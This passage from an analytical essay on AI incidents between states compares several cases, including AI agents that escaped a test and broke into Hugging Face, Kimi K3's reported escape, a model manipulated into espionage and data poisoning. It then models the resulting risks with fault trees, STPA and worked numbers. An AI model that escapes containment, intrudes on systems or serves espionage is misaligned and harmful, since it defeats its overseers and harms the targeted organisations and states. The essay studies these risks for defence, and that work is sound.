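If guilty governments learned to send warnings as often as innocent ones, the probability would stay at 50 per cent. The two governments could make lying harder by requiring warnings to include details that the victim can check, such as when the activity began and which machines it came from.

An outsider might also send a false message. Fraudsters have already used cloned voices to impersonate senior American officials, so a voice call would be a poor way to report an AI incident. A text link with secure authentication would be safer and would give both sides the same written record.

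Reports could also expose weaknesses. A rival that is notified that agents have escaped from a test learns that the developer's controls failed. For companies, this risk is often smaller than it seems. OpenAI, for example, published far more about its July break-in than another government would have needed for a warning. The risk is greater for armed forces, because an enemy could use a series of reports about one type of drone to work out when it is unreliable. A military notice should therefore describe what the system did and where, but not why.

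Critics also have good reason to doubt that Chinese officials will answer. Lim and Kok note that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001, American diplomats again struggled for hours to reach anyone after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

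Regular use would make the channel more reliable in an emergency. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have exchanged routine arms-control notices through centres staffed day and night, so an urgent message does not depend on finding the right official. The United States and China could set up similar centres for AI and let duty officers acknowledge messages without waiting for political approval. A leader who wanted to show anger could still refuse to talk. Chinese officials have also long worried that crisis links make it easier for American forces to operate close to China, and better equipment would not address that concern.

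Accusations of model theft may be the most immediate threat to the channel. On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent's proposal, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless, according to Lim and Kok. One of the firms was Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 model had reportedly escaped from a test environment that summer. Moonshot might hesitate to report another escape if it expected the details to reach the government that had accused it.

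Supporters can reply that the two countries still need to exchange warnings during disputes over spying, and may need to even more. The 1972 agreement lasted because naval officers kept it separate from most of the quarrels between their governments. The AI dialogue began within trade talks, where the same officials also negotiate tariffs, and either side could suspend it to gain concessions on other issues. The channel would be more likely to survive the next accusation if it had separate operators with authority to exchange warnings while trade talks are suspended.

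## Comparing the cases in one risk model

An incident channel can limit the damage once something has gone wrong. To decide what to prevent first, a government has to compare accidents, attacks and misuse with one another. The four cases differ in these ways:

| | Chinese ship | Hugging Face | Data and suppliers | Claude espionage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | No hostile person known | No person intended it | Hostile in the attacks; disputed for suppliers | Hostile |
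| Role of the AI system | Source of a false claim | Intruder | Target | Tool, after the operators had deceived it |
| Human checks | Officials found the error with aircraft already in the air | OpenAI's staff let testing continue after warnings | Users cannot read a model's weights | Operators approved the main steps; Anthropic noticed late |
| Path to harm between states | China takes a boarding for a deliberate challenge | A foreign victim suspects a state | Officials act on manipulated answers, or lose a model in a dispute | A victim retaliates, perhaps against the wrong state |
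| Main remedy | Check the sources before planning an operation | Contain and monitor agents; warn others early | Vet data, limit permissions, keep a second supplier | Monitor accounts and verify customers |

None of the cases led to fighting between states, so the row on paths to harm is mostly conjecture. The evidence about human checks is better, and it shows that they tended to take effect late. American officials, Hugging Face's staff and Anthropic all stopped something that was already well under way.

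Requiring a person to approve an AI agent's actions gives no protection if that person is a spy. The operators who used Claude for spying made it more effective by reviewing Claude's work.

The remedies also differ in how long they last. A corrected fault usually stays corrected, but a spy who loses one account can open another.

Many incidents would fit more than one column. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 incidents from a public database and identified six ways AI leads to harm, three intentional and three unintentional. She found that several can operate at once, as attack and misuse did in the Claude campaign. She treats failures of human oversight as separate from failures of the AI system, and the ship incident probably involved both. The database depends on press reports, so it is a poor guide to how common each mechanism is.

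### Fault trees and attack trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in 1961 for the launch controls of the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. An analyst starts with an unwanted outcome and works backwards to its possible causes, connecting them with gates. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For two independent causes with probabilities *p* and *q*, the arithmetic is:

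AND: p × q

OR: p + q − p × q

An attack tree has the same gates, but its lowest entries are an attacker's steps. Analysts often record the cost and skill each step requires as well as its chance of success. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, point out that the OR gate combines probabilities differently in an attack tree. If two independent faults have probabilities of 10 and 30 per cent, the chance of at least one is 37 per cent. A burglar who can try only one of two doors, with the same chances of success, will choose the better one and get in 30 per cent of the time.

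Some specialists doubt that analysts should assign probabilities to attacks. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) reports that the researchers who adapted fault trees to security in 2003 considered these probabilities debatable and recommended studying how a system fails instead.

An attack-fault tree shows how accidents and hostile acts can combine to cause harm. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024), in *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes*, illustrates this with a bank robbery. The robber needs the alarm off and the vault open. The alarm may be off because he hacked it or because of a power cut, which may be accidental or deliberate. He may crack the vault, or the staff may have left it open.

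A simple tree for false intelligence might look like this:

- False intelligence guides a decision during a crisis (AND)
  - A false claim enters a report (OR)
    - The AI model makes an error
    - Someone manipulates the model or its data
    - Someone forges evidence with AI
  - The checks miss the claim
  - A crisis is under way

Engineers call the smallest combinations of events that produce the outcome minimal cut sets. This tree has three, one for each source of the false claim, and all of them include a missed check. A check that worked against all three kinds of false claim would therefore reduce the whole risk, whereas a more accurate model would mainly reduce the risk from the first source.

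These trees are less good at showing how one protective measure can undermine another. Kolb and colleagues surveyed 14 methods of joint analysis and found that none had introduced special tools for this. To represent the safeguards that blocked Hugging Face's investigation, for example, an analyst has to show that the same safeguard prevents one harm when it is on and another when it is off. This requires a NOT gate, which basic fault trees do not have.

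### System-theoretic analysis

Accidents can also happen when every part works as its designers intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for such cases. It treats safety as a matter of control and has four main steps:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as an armed clash, and the hazardous situations that could lead to them.
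2. They draw the control structure, which shows who gives orders to whom and what information comes back.
3. They consider how each order could be unsafe. It might be missing when someone needs it, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time.
4. They work out why someone might give or omit such an order, and write rules to prevent it.

In the ship incident, the commanders were controllers who directed the boarding party and relied partly on the intelligence report. An order to board would have been unsafe because the report was false, even if the planners had followed every procedure. The analysts might require a second person to check the original intelligence before commanders order a boarding.

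STPA-Sec extends the method to hostile acts. Analysts use the same control structure but also consider how an adversary could cause an unsafe order, for instance by inserting false information. The rule about original intelligence should catch a chatbot's misreading, whether caused by a fault or by tampering with the chatbot, but not a forged cargo manifest, because the forgery would be part of the original intelligence.

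STPA and STPA-Sec are useful for finding missing controls, but neither produces a probability, so a government that can afford only one of two improvements needs another way to choose between them.

### Applications to AI in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a typical AI laboratory that uses agents to write its code. The analysis relied on public documents, which named someone with the authority to expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it and nobody who could pause a model.

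Laboratories may have unpublished internal arrangements, and Carlucci and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They also found that slow monitoring or intervention can make a sound control useless. This finding is consistent with OpenAI's decision to continue its hacking tests after the June alarm.

Carlucci and colleagues chose not to use fault trees because people might lose control of AI gradually, without any one part failing. They also chose not to estimate probabilities, because there is no record of catastrophic cases and no agreed way to divide the path to a catastrophe into measurable steps. They acknowledge that other analysts might have drawn the control structure differently.

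*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help engineers with safety analysis. The paper identifies accidents, such as a tool emailing a report that still contains unresolved errors, and hostile acts, such as someone altering the description of a system to steer the result. Both dangers would apply to an intelligence analyst's chatbot.

Other researchers have tried to quantify the risk of AI misuse. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying how often a harmful sequence of events begins, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much damage it does. They first estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how much a model of a given ability would add. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to hacking and finds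 that AI increases the risk of different attacks for different reasons. In some, it gives attackers new abilities, and in others it lets them attack more often or lets less skilled people take part.

Because few people know both AI and hacking well, these studies also used language models as substitute experts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that this is circular, since the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks are being assessed. Their paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, is based on a workshop with 22 specialists.

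Murray and colleagues measure the damage from hacking in dollars. This is sensible for a company or a regulator, but it leaves out the danger that a government will misread an intrusion and retaliate.

### False intelligence in a crisis

The following example, in which all numbers are invented, puts failures, attacks and misuse on one scale. A country's intelligence service issues 1,000 reports a year with the help of AI, and its government wants to know how often a false claim will go uncaught during an international crisis.

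| Source of the false claim | Reports or attempts per year | Share that produces a false claim | Share that checks miss | Share during a crisis | Expected events per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Failure: the model errs | 1,000 | 0.2% | 5% | 5% | 0.0050 |
| Attack: someone manipulates the model | 0.1 | 30% | 30% | 80% | 0.0072 |
| Misuse: someone forges evidence with AI | 0.2 | 20% | 50% | 80% | 0.0160 |
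| Total | | | | | 0.0282 |

An attempt rate of 0.1 per year means one attempt every ten years. For misuse, the 20 per cent is the chance that analysts initially accept the forgery. The checks miss more of the hostile falsehoods because attackers design them to be convincing. The total is about one event every 35 years.

The model's error rate is an average over all reports. Among alarms about rare cargo, the share of false ones would be much higher.

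The ranking of the three cases depends on when the false claims occur. Before the last percentage is applied, failures produce 0.1 uncaught false claims a year, compared with 0.009 from attacks and 0.02 from misuse. Failures therefore account for about 78 per cent of all uncaught false claims, but only 18 per cent of those during a crisis, because errors happen at any time, while hostile people can wait for the moment when a lie will do most damage. An intelligence service that reviewed its mistakes in ordinary years might wrongly conclude that it had little to fear from attacks and misuse.

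Removing every model error would reduce the total by only about 18 per cent. Halving all the miss rates would halve the total, because every path includes a missed check. Lowering all of those rates would probably take several improvements, since a second reader who catches a chatbot's mistake may be unable to recognise a forged photograph.

The example counts events without weighing their consequences. Someone who forges evidence will choose a lie that matters, whereas a chatbot may make a mistake about anything. If the average hostile event did three times as much harm as the average accidental failure, such failures would account for only about 7 per cent of the expected harm.

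The ship incident belongs in the first row, although officials caught the error. The Hugging Face break-in and the Claude espionage campaign did not involve false intelligence, so they need a second tree. Its unwanted outcome is a government retaliating against the wrong state. Runaway agents or spies could cause the intrusion, the victim would have to misjudge who was responsible, and a crisis would make retaliation more likely. An early warning through an incident channel would be one of the checks.

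### Testing the assumptions

Small changes to the example can alter both the total and the order of the three sources:

| Change | Failure | Attack | Misuse | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.0050 | 0.0072 | 0.0160 | 0.0282 |
| The model makes no errors | 0 | 0.0072 | 0.0160 | 0.0232 |
| All miss rates halve | 0.0025 | 0.0036 | 0.0080 | 0.0141 |
| All miss rates halve, but hostile attempts double | 0.0025 | 0.0072 | 0.0160 | 0.0257 |
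| Attacks become impossible, so the attackers forge evidence | 0.0050 | 0 | 0.0240 | 0.0290 |
| Checks miss 20% of model errors during a crisis | 0.0200 | 0.0072 | 0.0160 | 0.0432 |
| AI helps with 10,000 reports a year | 0.0500 | 0.0072 | 0.0160 | 0.0732 |

Hostile people respond to defences. Qi and colleagues describe safety as reducing risk under fairly stable conditions and security as a contest in which each side adapts to the other. If better checks led attackers and forgers to try twice as often, the total would fall by 9 per cent instead of 50.

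A perfect defence against attacks on the model could slightly increase the total risk. In this example, a forgery is slightly more likely to succeed than an attack on the model, so the total would rise if every attacker switched to forgery. That is an extreme case, because attackers who could forge evidence just as easily would probably have done so already. But a government should not count all of the blocked risk as a gain.

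Attackers can also take advantage of accidents. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg gives the example of a system that fails if either of its two components fails. A component fails only if it has a random fault, which is 50 per cent likely, and is also attacked, which costs 10 units. An attacker who must act before seeing any faults needs to spend 20 units for a 75 per cent chance of success. One who can see the faults first has the same chance but never spends more than 10 units, and spends 7.5 on average. Similarly, a spy who knew when an intelligence service was short of staff could act then, so the average miss rate would understate the danger.

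The example also assumes that its numbers are independent. In a real crisis, leaders want quick answers and analysts hurry, so the checks are likely to get worse when they matter most. If the checks missed 20 per cent of model errors during a crisis instead of 5, failure would become the largest source. Miss rates for attacks and forgeries might rise too, but they are already too high to quadruple.

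Jackson and colleagues found that most current risk models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified. But it is hard to avoid, because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly. Five numbers have 10 pairs, ten have 45, and the twelve in the false-intelligence example have 66. A Bayesian network can represent these connections by giving each event different probabilities depending on what else has happened, but someone has to estimate those probabilities too.

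### Learning from few events

Experience will not quickly show whether the total is right, because a few years without an event would be weak evidence that the risk is low. At a rate of 0.0282 events a year, there is a 92 per cent chance that three years will pass without one. If the true rate were ten times as high, the chance would still be 43 per cent.

Errors that the checks catch are much more common than errors they miss. In the example, the model makes two errors a year, and the checks catch 1.9 of them on average. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation and healthcare collect extensive data on near misses as well as accidents. An intelligence service that did the same would learn how often its model makes errors and which checks catch them.

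It would still not know how many errors it had missed. It could estimate the number by planting known errors in exercises, as researchers did when they tested doctors who were using a chatbot. It would learn less about real attacks from exercises, because their designers may not think of the tricks a foreign intelligence service would use.

### Ranges and scenarios

Given so little data, a single figure such as 0.0282 looks far more precise than it is. Suppose that the number of reports is known, but that each of the three percentages for failure is only 90 per cent likely to be within a factor of three of its true value. If the mistakes in the estimates are unrelated, they partly cancel out. Under a common statistical assumption (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the 90 per cent range for the result is a factor of

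3^√3 ≈ 6.7

in either direction, or from about 0.0007 to 0.034 events a year. If the same overconfident official supplied all three percentages, they might all be wrong in the same direction. The factor would then be 3³, or 27, and the range would run from about 0.0002 to 0.135. Even the narrower range extends well above the central figure for misuse, so nobody could be confident that failure was the smallest source.

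Murray and colleagues handle more complicated cases by asking experts for a most likely value and a range, then running a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation repeatedly draws a possible value for each number and calculates the result, which gives a spread of outcomes instead of one figure. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M., 2025) uses broad bands of likelihood and severity and requires assessors to document their assumptions. Bands are less precise, which is an advantage when the evidence doesn't justify exact numbers.

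A range does not help if the model has left out something important. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend using several models with different assumptions. They argue that agreement between the models on which measure works best may matter more than agreement on the total. They also note that models covering only some possible scenarios tend to underestimate the overall risk. The false-intelligence tree, for example, leaves out the unforeseen interactions that Perrow expected in complex systems, and competition between states that makes both sides rush.

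Once AI helps with more than about 4,600 reports a year, removing all model errors reduces the total more than halving the miss rates does. But no perfect model is available. Halving all the miss rates reduces the total more than halving the model's errors in the original example, with 10,000 reports, and when checks deteriorate in a crisis. Even if hostile attempts double after the checks improve, the two measures are equally good. They may not cost the same, but a government could reasonably start with the checks without knowing the true total.

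A government could not use the same estimates to declare the system safe. The American aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and engineers have long experience of testing aircraft parts against such limits. To apply a similar limit to false intelligence, a government would need a defensible upper estimate of the risk, including the risk from attacks it had not thought of.
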